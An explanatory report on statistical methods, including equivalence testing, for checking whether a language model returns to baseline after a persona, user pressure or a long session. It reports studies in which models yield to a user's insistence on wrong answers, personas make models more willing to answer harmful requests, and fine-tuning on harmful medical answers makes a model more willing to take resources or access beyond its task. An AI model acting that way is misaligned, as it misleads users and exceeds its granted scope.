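# Testing whether a language model's behaviour has returned to its baseline

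## What is compared when a model is said to be back at its baseline?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that release such models as assistants train them further to reply, by default, in the voice of a helpful AI. Users and developers often tell the model to answer as someone else, such as a historical figure, a tutor or a character from a novel, and later they may tell it to stop. Testing for a return to baseline means checking statistically whether the replies after the instruction to stop match those the model would have given if nobody had assigned the character.

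Researchers can measure a model's default voice. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) put the same 240 questions to three open models under 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and again with no role. In the no-role condition, they gave the models either no instruction or a line such as "Respond as yourself". They concluded that training steers a model towards its assistant persona but ties it only loosely to that persona.

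For example, a developer might write in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, that the model is the captain of a nineteenth-century sailing ship. A user talks to the captain for a while, then tells the model to drop the role and answer as itself. The captain prompt and the user's conversation with the captain are the exposure, the influence whose effect somebody wants to undo. The instruction to drop the role is the counter-prompt.

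This exposure exists only in the conversation. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that every user of the model shares, so a fresh conversation without the captain prompt starts clean. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, does change the weights, so its effects carry over into fresh conversations. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tried both routes on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Fine-tuning it on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers cut its share of acceptable replies on a different subject, whether it would take more resources or access than its task needs, by 12 percentage points compared with fine-tuning on correct answers. Pasting 100 of the harmful exchanges into the conversation moved that share by less than one point. Because 100 examples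 are far fewer than 6,000, the experiment doesn't prove that context is the weaker route in general, but it does show that little can be inferred about one route from a result about the other. A counter-prompt can only add text to a conversation, so tests of whether it worked also concern exposures that stay in the conversation.

### Behaviour as a distribution

A model asked what to pack for a weekend away may list a raincoat in one conversation and leave it out in another. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token and, in ordinary use, draws one at random according to those probabilities. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, therefore define a model as a mapping from an input to a probability distribution over outputs. The model's behaviour on a prompt, in a given context,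 is that distribution.

The distribution is too large to write out in full, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^250 possible replies of fifty tokens. A tester can instead collect many replies and estimate the properties that matter, such as the share that mention the sea. Comparing one reply from before the counter-prompt with one from after it is close to useless, as Rauba and colleagues point out, because two replies from an unchanged model also differ.

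### The three arms

The tester puts a fixed list of questions, the probe set, to the model under three conditions, called arms. In the baseline arm (B), the model answers without any exposure. In the exposed arm (E), it answers after the captain prompt and the conversation with the captain, but before any attempt to undo their effects. In the recovered arm (R), it answers after the exposure and the counter-prompt.

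Two subtractions follow. The induced shift, E − B, is what the exposure did. The residual difference, R − B, is what remains after the counter-prompt. Dividing the residual difference by the induced shift gives the retained fraction:

(R − B) / (E − B)

A value of 1 means the counter-prompt had no effect, and a value of 0 means the measure has returned to its baseline. A negative value means the recovered arm has overshot the baseline, as when a model that has just stopped playing a captain avoids mentioning the sea even when asked about boats.

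*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison, with a pushy user in place of the captain. The user insists on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then asks the model to ignore all that and answer from the facts. Because the models were open and the answers were single letters, Shnaidman could read the probability of each option directly from the model, without sampling. The table shows results for two of these models on 500 questions about common misconceptions, alongside invented figures for the captain. The captain row gives the share of replies with nautical language, and the other two rows give the average probability of the wrong answer the user pushed.

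| Case | B | E | R | Induced shift (points) | Residual difference (points) | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's captain (invented) | 5% | 85% | 8% | 80 | 3 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Shnaidman | 16.6% | 89.7% | 66.5% | 73.1 | 49.9 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Shnaidman | 9.6% | 92.6% | 10.7% | 83.0 | 1.1 | 0.01 |

The baseline column is needed because a model tends to choose some wrong answers even before anyone argues for them. Without it, the 10.7 percent in the last row would look like damage, although nearly all of it was already present at baseline.

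The exposed arm is needed because R will also match B when the exposure had no effect. Kaplan's 100 pasted exchanges, for example, did not shift the model's replies about resources and access. If a tester had added a counter-prompt after them and found those replies level with the baseline, the match would not have shown recovery, because there was no shift to undo, and the retained fraction would have been noise divided by noise. Yet the same exchanges did have an effect on another measure. The model, which reasons in writing before it answers, left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered because it used up its token allowance, against none when the pasted answers were correct. A shift on one measure therefore does not support a claim about recovery on another.

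A model can likewise fail to adopt a role it is assigned. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked for its name, and it answered that it was Qwen, a large language model. A tester who used that role and question could record a full recovery after any counter-prompt, even gibberish, because the role had not changed the answer in the first place.

An induced persona can also fade without a counter-prompt. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) held dialogues of more than 100 rounds with seven models playing fictional characters. The models' replies drifted back towards the no-persona baseline without any instruction to stop, and did so faster when the user set tasks than when the user interviewed the character. If a tester measures E at the second turn and R at the sixtieth, any fading in between will be mistaken for an effect of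 the counter-prompt. The exposed arm therefore has to come from the same depth of conversation as the recovered arm, and the tester has to decide what to put in place of the counter-prompt.

### What "back to baseline" can mean

People who say a model is "back at its baseline" may be making claims of very different strength. The weakest is that its average score on one trait matches the baseline. A stronger claim is that the rates of several behaviours match, such as how often the model refuses, calls itself an AI or uses sailors' words. The strongest is that the whole distribution of responses matches for every prompt. If the distributions match, then the averages and the rates of any behaviour a grader could score from the replies also match, but averages and rates can match even when the distributions differ.

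An average score can match the baseline even when the individual replies don't. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses a rubric in which a reply scores 3 if it plays the role fully, 2 if it identifies itself as an AI but keeps some attributes of the role, 1 if it answers as an AI with no trace of the role, and 0 if it shows no trace of the role and refuses the question. Suppose every baseline reply scores 1 and every reply in the exposed arm scores 3. After the counter-prompt, half the replies score 0 and half score 2. The average is then 1.0, the same as the baseline, and the retained fraction is zero, even though none of the replies after the counter-prompt scores 1.

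That case is invented, but milder versions turn up in real data. In a preliminary run Kaplan scored a fine-tuned model on seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score did not move, although acceptable replies on the questions about resources and access fell by about 18 points. (The run used few questions, and the plausible range went from about 7 points to 30.)

A model can also recover one behaviour without recovering another. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied an agent named Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, whose software supplied the persona at the start of a session and dropped it on later turns. The baseline here was the agent with its persona. When the user objected, some agents went back to chatting normally, as Paul would. A test that scored only the tone of the conversation would have counted these agents as recovered. But when Fraile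 Navarro asked 18 of them whom the user was talking to, only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents whose software had kept supplying the persona. Fraile Navarro adopted the coding scheme behind these counts after the graders had disagreed, but the scheme fixed in advance gave similar results, 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.

Scoring several behaviours catches such cases if the tester listed the right ones, but it can still miss a change in which prompts trigger a behaviour. For example, the model might refuse 5 percent of the probe set both before the captain and after the counter-prompt, but refuse questions about drug doses at baseline and questions about boats later. The refusal rates would match even though the distribution of refusals had changed.

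Almost nothing meets the standard of an exact match between whole distributions. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a model whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, and then asked again with dots in "R.A." The probability of "Yes" went from about 0.870 to 0.948. (One description of the experiment also has "a great man" in the second question, so the dots may not explain the whole change.) With 168,700 replies to each version, a standard test rejected equality with near certainty. If a change that small moves the distribution, a whole conversation with a sea captain that remains in the context after the counter-prompt will surely move it too. It is therefore more useful to ask how far apart the distributions are than whether they match exactly. A test can also detect differences only in the features it measures. Rauba and colleagues compare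 replies by a numerical score of similarity in meaning, and they warn that finding no shift in those scores does not mean the full distributions are identical.

Averages are still useful. If nautical language in customer emails is the only concern, measuring it is enough. But someone who compares two averages and then writes that "the model is back to baseline" is claiming much more than they checked.

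### Reading the numbers

Suppose the probe set has 400 questions and the tester collects one reply to each in every arm. Nautical language appears in 20 baseline replies (5 percent) and 32 recovered replies (8 percent), a residual difference of 3 percentage points. This difference could be a lasting effect of the captain persona, or it could be due to chance.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a share p measured on n independent replies, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points for a model that gets half of 164 questions right. For the captain, it is 1.1 points in the baseline arm and 1.4 in the recovered arm. The standard error of the difference between the arms is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 1.7 points. This calculation treats the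 arms as unrelated samples. Since both arms answer the same questions, the tester can instead take the difference on each question, which usually gives a smaller standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this method wherever feasible.

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the experiment, 95 percent of such ranges would contain the true value. Here it extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.4 to 6.4 points.

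The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, usually that there is no difference. Here it is that the true share of nautical replies is the same in R as in B. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if that assumption holds. For 32 replies against 20, it is about 0.085. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis only when p is below 0.05, so this tester would report no significant difference. The confidence interval shows why that result calls for caution, since the data are consistent with a perfect return but also with a model that gives nautical replies more than twice as often as before. Showing that a difference is small requires another procedure, equivalence testing.

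A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, which here means finding leftover captain behaviour in a model that has none. At the conventional 0.05 threshold, this is expected in one in twenty tests where the null hypothesis is true. Kaplan checked the rate by comparing two samples from each of 40 arms, so the true difference was always zero. The 95 percent interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons.

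Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. If the captain left a residue of 3 points, the test above would detect it about two times in five. Kaplan calculates that a difference must be 2.8 standard errors for such a test to detect it 80 percent of the time, or about 5 points for the captain. Detecting a 2.5-point difference that often would take 1,600 questions in each arm, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

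## Does telling a model to drop an earlier influence restore its behaviour?

Telling a model to drop an earlier influence usually restores its behaviour only in part, judging by a handful of experiments published in 2025 and 2026. An instruction to disregard earlier messages weakens their effect and sometimes removes nearly all of it, but the messages stay in the conversation and the model still computes its replies from them. Deleting the messages is far more reliable. A few added texts undo the whole effect and then push the model's behaviour past its baseline in the opposite direction.

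These experiments cover a stubborn user, long working sessions with a coding agent, a distressing story and characters that fade over time. None of them gave a model a character to play and then told it to stop, so any conclusion about the ship's captain is an inference from related cases.

### Asking the model to ignore a claim

The experiment with the insistent user is the most detailed of them. Shnaidman tested seven small open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Each model answered 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic subjects. For each question, a fixed random procedure picked one wrong answer for the user to push. The user first said that this answer might be right, then that they were pretty sure of it, then that it was definitely correct, and the model answered after each message.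 The user then backed down, first with a "maybe" and then with the full reset instruction.

The table gives the average probability of the pushed answer at baseline (B), after the strongest message (E) and after the final reset (R), for eight of the fourteen combinations of model and question set.

| Model | Questions | B | E | R | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU-Pro | 9.1% | 92.5% | 72.6% | 0.76 |
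| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 8.1% | 97.1% | 34.3% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MMLU-Pro | 8.4% | 95.7% | 35.6% | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 7.6% | 93.3% | 11.3% | 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU-Pro | 9.1% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA | 10.5% | 82.6% | 35.2% | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 12.6% | 85.2% | 6.8% | −0.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TruthfulQA | 8.7% | 23.9% | 9.6% | 0.06 |

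(For Llama and Gemma, the baseline figures come from a fresh conversation with a nearly identical prompt.)

For all seven models, the reset left a larger residue on the harder questions. This may be because the models had less relevant knowledge, since in a fresh conversation they answered only 27 to 46 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Qwen2.5-7B kept much less of the shift than Qwen2.5-1.5B, but Qwen2.5-14B did no better than Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro. Gemma-2-9B appeared to recover well on TruthfulQA, but the user had shifted it by only 15 points.

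Shnaidman also calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for each residual difference. Eleven of the fourteen intervals lie wholly above zero, so some of the user's influence survived the reset in those cases. Two include zero. The last, for Llama on TruthfulQA, lies wholly below zero, from −8.0 to −3.6 points. After an argument and a reset, Llama on average gave the wrong answer less probability than it would have if nobody had argued for it. The probability was higher than at baseline on 56 percent of the individual questions, but the average was lower because of larger falls on a minority of questions.

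An average close to baseline can hide many changes in individual answers. Qwen2.5-7B retained only about 1 percent of the shift on TruthfulQA after the reset, yet it got 51 of the 500 questions wrong that it had answered correctly at baseline, and 34 right that it had answered incorrectly. Sampling noise can't explain these changes, because Shnaidman did not sample the answers. The different wording of the two prompts may explain some of them.

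Shnaidman ran several controls to explain the residue. Conversations of the same length with neutral reminders in place of the pressure left a residual difference of −0.7 points, averaged over all fourteen combinations, against 30.3 points after the pressure, so length alone was not the cause. When Shnaidman shuffled the TruthfulQA options after the argument, the smallest Qwen model chose the pushed answer under its new letter 55 percent of the time and the old letter about as often as chance would predict, so it was not merely repeating a letter.

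Other controls mentioned the wrong answer without arguing for it. A remark that some people bring up this answer left a residue of 16.5 points after a reset. A statement that the answer was unsupported or incorrect still left 7.2 points. This matters for the wording of a counter-prompt, since an instruction such as "stop talking like a sea captain" mentions the captain again. These experiments didn't test whether a persona behaves like a multiple-choice option in this respect, but a tester could easily compare a counter-prompt that names the role with one that doesn't.

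### Removing the history

Shnaidman then compared ways of undoing the pressure. Some keep the whole conversation and add an instruction, while others delete or rewrite it. A model counted as recovered on a question set if five averages, including accuracy and the probability of the answer the pressure favoured, were all within preset tolerances of the baseline.

| Operation | What happens to the earlier messages | Recovered, of 14 |
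|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reset | All stay | 2 |
| User says the earlier claim was wrong | All stay | 2 |
| Stronger instruction in the system prompt | All stay | 2 |
| Model told to verify the answer first | All stay | 3 |
| Neutral summary | A two-line summary replaces them | 11 |
| Reconstruction of the task | A restatement of the question replaces them | 12 |
| Truncation, with the reset instruction kept | None stay | 14 |
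| Deletion | None stay | 14 |

(The ordinary reset's count of two may be one too high. The tolerance on the pushed answer applies in both directions, and by the published averages only Gemma-2-9B on TruthfulQA could meet every condition.)

The gap between 2 or 3 and 14 is large, but the rows are not equally informative. Deletion could hardly fail, because it leaves the model with almost the same prompt as in the baseline arm. Truncation is a better test because it keeps the words "reset the conversation" and removes only what came before them. Its success shows that the reset instruction does no harm by itself.

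The summary's three failures can't be leftover persuasion. The summary mentions that the conversation covered some answer options but doesn't name the one the user pushed, so the model couldn't know which it was. The failures must have another cause, such as the changed wording of the prompt. A few failures among the operations that keep the history could have the same harmless cause, but eleven or twelve could not, and residues of 60 points certainly could not.

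The instruction to verify the answer first also had little chance to work. Shnaidman scored the next token, which had to be an option letter, so the models could not write out a check before answering. A model that reasons at length before it answers might use such an instruction better.

Shnaidman tested how much of the history has to be removed, using five combinations with large residues that averaged 46.2 points. The final reset instruction was kept throughout. Removing the user's most forceful message reduced the residue to 40.8 points. Removing the two most forceful left 27.8 points, although the one remaining message only suggested that the answer might be right. Removing all three reduced the residue to 0.1 points.

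The history also contained the model's own answers, in which it had often agreed with the user. Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the user's pressure from any tendency the model has to stay consistent with what it has already written. This matters for personas because a developer who deletes the captain prompt but keeps the captain's replies in the conversation still leaves the model dozens of examples of how to follow that prompt.

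### Adding text that supplies the answer

Shnaidman overcame the pressure while leaving every message in place by adding a block of "trusted evidence", built from the benchmark's own answer key, to the reset instruction. Across all fourteen combinations, accuracy was 93 percent with this evidence, compared with 37 percent after an ordinary reset. The model chose the pushed answer on 4 percent of questions, down from 41 percent.

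But the evidence moved the models past their baseline. On MMLU-Pro they reached 90 percent accuracy with the evidence, about twice what the best of them achieved in a fresh conversation. The average probability of the answer the user had pushed ended 5.5 points below its baseline. The evidence replaced the user's influence with a stronger one in the opposite direction, which is useful for getting correct answers but doesn't restore the original behaviour.

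Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in much larger models. In *ContextEcho*, they tested whether long working sessions change how a model talks about itself. The exposure was three transcripts of real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rather than an assigned persona. One transcript ran to more than 9,600 turns. At chosen points they copied the conversation, set the work aside in the copy and asked questions such as which programming language the model liked best. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the replies from 0 (an unhedged personal claim) to 3 (a fully hedged reply in the manner of an AI assistant). For a baseline, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

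Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from ten organisations, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Claude models, mostly in April and May 2026. Late in the longest session, 17 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after the filler. The text before the questions was about 30,000 characters long, so the models saw only a small part of the session at once.

A session this long exceeds the amount of text a model can take in, so the software periodically replaces older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. Compaction did not reliably help, although it resembles Shnaidman's neutral summary, which mostly worked. Ding and colleagues compared scores before and after five compactions in four Claude models, and the gap from the filler baseline grew about as often as it shrank.

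The results for compaction and the neutral summary may not conflict. A compaction summary is meant to carry the work forward, whereas Shnaidman's summary deliberately left out the user's claim. The measurements also came about 100 turns after compaction, so three of the models could have been completely reset and then drifted again. In a separate test, a gap had opened by turn 1 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, by turn 5 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and by turn 25 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The fourth model, Claude Opus 4.1, had not drifted, so it had nothing to reset.

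A short message placed just before the question, which Ding and colleagues call an anchor, did raise the scores. The message, about 80 tokens long, states that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gives an example in which the assistant answers a request with only a computer command. The anchor brought the average score close to the maximum of 3 on nearly all of the 23 models. Ding and colleagues describe this as restoring the trained assistant manner.

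The figures for the four Claude models don't support the word "restoring". In the table, B is the score after filler, E is the score after the session, and R is the score after both the session and the anchor.

| Model | B | E | R | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 | −0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 | −0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 | −2.4 |
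| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 | No shift to undo |

All four overshot. Sonnet 4.5 had lost 0.6 points during the session, and the anchor added more than 2. Opus 4.1 had lost nothing, and the anchor raised it by 1.8 points anyway. Ding and colleagues concede that the anchor is a "generic compliance amplifier" and no specific remedy for drift. The overshoot is also unsurprising given the wording, because a model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences needs only to repeat this to score 3. (The comparison is with filler text. If these models score higher in an empty conversation, the true overshoot is smaller.)

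Ding and colleagues inserted up to twenty ordinary exchanges between the anchor and the five questions, and Sonnet 4.5 still scored 3 on every question. A tester who checked only for leftover influence from the coding session would mistake the anchor's lasting effect for a durable recovery.

The two halves of the anchor also affected different behaviours. Besides the questions about preferences, Ding and colleagues asked the models for a single computer command with no explanation. The reminder alone brought the preference scores to about 3, but the models followed the format request only about 30 percent of the time. The example alone raised compliance to about 95 percent but left the preference scores at the level they had reached during the session. A counter-prompt can evidently correct the behaviour it addresses without correcting others.

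### A relaxation text after a distressing story

A counter-prompt doesn't have to mention the exposure. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a questionnaire that measures anxiety in people. It has twenty statements, such as "I am tense", and total scores run from 20 to 80. The researchers use "anxiety" as a metaphor for the model's answers and don't claim that GPT-4 feels anything.

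The average score was 30.8 at baseline. It rose to 67.8 when a first-person account of a traumatic event, about 300 words long, came before each statement, and fell to 44.4 when a relaxation exercise of similar length followed the account. The retained fraction, meaning the share of the shift that remained, is (44.4 − 30.8) / (67.8 − 30.8), or 0.37.

The scores behind this average vary widely. Ben-Zion and colleagues tested every combination of five accounts and five exercises. After an exercise that ChatGPT had written for chatbots, the average score was 35.6, and the score for two of the accounts was 31, level with the baseline. After an exercise set in a winter landscape, the average was 54. A military account was the hardest to counteract. Its average across the exercises was 61.6, so about two thirds of the shift it had caused remained. Neutral text in place of the exercise had little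 effect, so the improvement came from the exercise's content, not the extra words.

The result is at best suggestive for current models. Ben-Zion and colleagues tested one version of GPT-4 between November 2023 and March 2024, and ran each pairing of account and exercise once. The exercise also contained no instruction to disregard the account. Both texts stayed in the prompt, so the score probably reflects a mix of their effects.

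### Why the results differ

Differences in what the counter-prompts contained explain much of the apparent conflict between Shnaidman, who found that an added instruction failed, and Ding and colleagues, who found that one worked. Shnaidman's reset told the model to ignore the user but not what to answer instead, while Ding and colleagues' anchor nearly dictated the reply. The closest equivalent to the anchor in Shnaidman's experiment is the trusted evidence, which also worked despite the intact history and also overshot.

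The exposures also differed. Shnaidman's user argued for a particular answer to the same question the model had to answer again. The coding session affected the model's general manner but contained no argument about whether a model can have a favourite language. A specific instruction may displace a general manner more easily than it displaces a specific claim. A captain persona is somewhere between the two because it supplies both a manner of speaking and specific claims, such as the captain's name and ship.

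The two studies also differ in their measure and criterion. Shnaidman's main measure is a probability that can rise or fall, and a recovered model has to come close to its own baseline. In *ContextEcho*, Ding and colleagues use a four-point scale and count a high score as success. All four Claude models in the table would fail Shnaidman's criterion. The models in Shnaidman's study that got 90 percent on MMLU-Pro with the answers in their context would be its best recoveries if judged by the *ContextEcho* criterion.

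Model size may matter too, but we can't tell how much from these studies because they also differ in other ways. The largest model Shnaidman tested has 14 billion weights, while Ding and colleagues tested mostly much larger ones. Running Shnaidman's protocol on the larger models would help isolate the effect of size.

If a model has been playing a ship's captain, the most likely result of telling it to stop depends on the wording. After "Ignore the role", it would probably still show traces of the captain, and after "you are an AI model and have never been to sea", it might avoid mentioning boats. A developer who needs the original behaviour and doesn't need to keep the conversation should start a new one.

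### Personas that fade without an instruction

A model's behaviour can partly return to its baseline over a long dialogue without a counter-prompt. Luz de Araujo and colleagues kept the description of a character, such as the vampire Lestat or the computer HAL 9000, in the system prompt throughout dialogues of more than 100 rounds. At ten points in each dialogue, they asked the model test questions and compared its replies with those of the same model without a persona.

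To see how distinct the two sets of replies were, they searched for combinations of words typical of one set and not the other. In the last round they found 41 percent fewer such combinations than at the start (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 46 percent). The replies had become much harder to tell apart, but more than half of the distinguishing patterns remained. The characters also faded in larger models, but less.

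Behaviours also moved in different directions. Models with a persona were at first more willing than the baseline to answer harmful requests, but they approached the baseline as the conversation went on. They were also more likely to refuse harmless requests, and this tendency grew in dialogues that interviewed the character. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first answered a question about how to stage a fictional massacre for a television programme, but refused to answer it after 102 rounds.

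Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the persona description. If so, adding text can sometimes weaken an exposure without addressing it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the residues Shnaidman found, because Shnaidman measured only a turn or two after the pressure ended, while the persona faded over dozens of rounds. We don't know how quickly the effect of the pushed answers would have faded over a hundred rounds of other conversation.

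### Equivalence tests in neighbouring work

None of these four studies used an equivalence test, which counts two conditions as equivalent only if the data rule out a difference as large as a preset margin. Shnaidman comes closest by setting numerical tolerances, but requires only the averages to fall within them, not the uncertainty around those averages. A search of the preprint server arXiv for work since 2025 found no study that used an equivalence test to compare a model's behaviour before it adopted a persona with its behaviour after a counter-prompt, though one search of one server could easily miss such a study.

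It did find equivalence tests of other comparisons between language-model results, so the method can be used on such results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares eight models pair by pair, with a margin of 5 percentage points. *NOLLI* (2026) compares scores on puzzles in English and Korean, with a margin of 10 points. All twelve models that scored well enough to be included passed. An ordinary significance test detected a difference between the languages for four of them, but the difference was never more than 4.8 points, so their scores still counted as equivalent.

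*Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) gives a model with a persona a personality questionnaire before and after news of a life event, and again after three unrelated questions about scheduling, the weather and office supplies. The same personas also fill in the questionnaire twice with no event in between, which shows how much the scores vary without one. Adding a counter-prompt before the final questionnaire would turn this into a test of recovery.

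*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) has the opposite aim, to keep a persona from fading by repeating its instructions during the conversation. Its six conditions showed no significant overall difference at the first scored point (p = 0.57), but according to the paper this "does not establish baseline equivalence". In a separate analysis that adjusted for other variables, one condition scored slightly lower than the control at the same point (p = 0.039).

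## Why does finding no significant difference not show a return to baseline?

Finding no significant difference doesn't show a return to baseline because a test can miss a real difference, especially when the tester collects little data. A large p-value, such as the 0.57 in the persona-drift experiment, means chance alone would often produce a difference at least as big as the observed one. A modest real difference might produce such a result just as often.

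Suppose the captain persona still clearly affects the model's replies after the counter-prompt. A persona claim is a reply in which the model speaks as if it had lived a human life, for example by recalling its years at sea. Suppose the true rate of persona claims is 4 percent at baseline (mostly stray phrases such as "in my experience") and 12 percent after the counter-prompt. With 50 replies in each arm, an ordinary test at the 0.05 threshold would find no significant difference about two times in three. It would miss the difference 44 percent of the time with 100 replies per arm, about 15 percent with 200, and about 1 percent with 400.

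The model is equally far from its baseline in all four cases. If a non-significant result counts as a pass, the smallest study has the best chance of passing. Careless scoring also makes a pass more likely, because random grading errors make a difference between the arms harder to detect.

The rule also goes wrong with very large samples. With enough replies, a test will find even a trivial difference significant, as one did when dots in R.A. Fisher's name changed a model's answers. A model whose behaviour is practically back to baseline would then fail because the tester collected so many replies.

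The mistake is common outside AI research. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles that one psychology journal had published up to August 2016. In almost all of them, the conclusion was based on a non-significant result.

### An early remedy and its flaw

Pharmacologists face the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Many of them used to test for a difference and then check that the study had enough power to detect one big enough to matter. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, compared this practice, called the power approach, with two one-sided tests, which have since become the standard method for such drugs. According to Schuirmann, the power approach usually required a non-significant result at the 0.05 level and an estimated power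 of 0.80.

The power check keeps out the smallest studies, but a model still passes whenever the test finds no significant difference. Suppose a tester collects 325 replies per arm and finds persona claims in 4 percent of the baseline arm and 7 percent of the recovered arm. The standard error is about 1.8 points, which gives the study 80 percent power to detect a 5-point difference, the smallest that matters. The p-value is 0.09, so the model passes. But the 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 5.9 points, so the true difference could plausibly be more than 5 points.

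Now suppose the tester collects 2,000 replies per arm and finds the same two percentages. The interval shrinks to between 1.8 and 4.2 points, so the residue is almost certainly too small to matter. But the p-value falls far below 0.05, so the model now fails under the power approach, even though the evidence that the residue is small is stronger than when the model passed.

### Two one-sided tests

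No experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero, as Lakens points out, but an experiment can rule out differences of a chosen size or larger. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) does this by reversing the usual null hypothesis. The tester starts by assuming that the arms differ by at least the chosen size, called the equivalence margin, and needs evidence to reject that assumption.

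The tester first fixes the margin, m, which depends on how much leftover persona the intended use can tolerate. Write δ for the true residual difference and D for the observed one. The recovered arm could be too far from the baseline on either side, so there are two null hypotheses:

- δ ≤ −m, meaning that the recovered arm is below the baseline by at least the margin
- δ ≥ +m, meaning that it is above the baseline by at least the margin

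For each hypothesis, the tester measures how far D is from the margin, in standard errors (SE):

z₁ = (D + m) / SE

z₂ = (D − m) / SE

If δ were exactly −m, z₁ would reach 1.645 only 5 percent of the time. A value of 1.645 or more therefore rejects the first hypothesis at the 5 percent level. In the same way, a z₂ of −1.645 or less rejects the second. TOST declares equivalence only if the data reject both. (These cut-offs assume large samples. For smaller ones, Lakens uses the t distribution, which makes them slightly stricter.)

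The condition on z₁ is the same as D − 1.645 × SE ≥ −m, and the condition on z₂ is the same as D + 1.645 × SE ≤ m. The left-hand sides are the two ends of the 90 percent confidence interval, so the tester can apply both tests by checking whether the whole interval lies between −m and +m.

The interval is 90 percent because it leaves out 5 percent at each end, so comparing each end with its margin is equivalent to one test at the 5 percent level. A 95 percent interval leaves out only 2.5 percent at each end, so requiring it to fit inside the margins would mean running both tests at the 2.5 percent level.

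TOST has at most a 5 percent risk of wrongly declaring equivalence, even though it uses two tests at 5 percent each, because both tests must reject and at most one of the null hypotheses can be true. If the true residue is at least m above the baseline, TOST can go wrong only by rejecting δ ≥ +m, which happens at most 5 percent of the time whatever the other test's result. *Sample size determination for proving equivalence* (1999) applies this reasoning, the intersection-union principle, to the ratio of two averages and also pairs a 5 percent test with a 90 percent interval.

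The choice between a 90 and a 95 percent interval occasionally decides the result of an equivalence test. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into loudspeaker settings. Eleven listeners rated its settings and those chosen by GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale. The small model scored 0.115 points higher on average, with a p-value of 0.095. Stylianou and colleagues noted that this non-significant difference did not prove the models equivalent, so they ran an equivalence test (TOST) with a margin of 0.25 points. The 90 percent interval, from 0.002 to 0.229, lies within the margin. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.020 to 0.250, which reaches the margin, so the result under the stricter rule would depend on rounding.

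### A worked example and the four possible results

The tester in the earlier example finds persona claims in 4 percent of baseline replies and 7 percent of recovered replies, and uses a margin of 5 points. With 100 replies per arm, the standard error of the difference is √(0.04 × 0.96/100 + 0.07 × 0.93/100), or about 3.2 points.

An ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.35, so the difference is not significant. For TOST, z₁ is (3 + 5)/3.2, or about 2.5, well above the 1.645 needed to reject a shortfall of 5 points or more. But z₂ is (3 − 5)/3.2, or about −0.6, and it would have to be below −1.645 to reject an excess of 5 points or more. The 90 percent interval, from −2.3 to 8.3 points, also extends past 5 points. The study has therefore shown neither a difference nor a return to baseline.

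With 2,000 replies per arm and the same percentages, the standard error is 0.7 points. The ordinary p-value is far below 0.001, so some effect of the persona almost certainly remains. But z₂ is now about −2.8 and the 90 percent interval runs from 1.8 to 4.2 points, so the remaining effect is smaller than the margin. The arms differ, but they are equivalent in the sense that they are close enough for a stated purpose.

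An ordinary test and TOST can each be significant or not, so Lakens distinguishes four results. The table gives an invented example of each, with a margin of 5 points.

| Replies per arm | B | R | 90% interval (points) | Significant difference? | Equivalent? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
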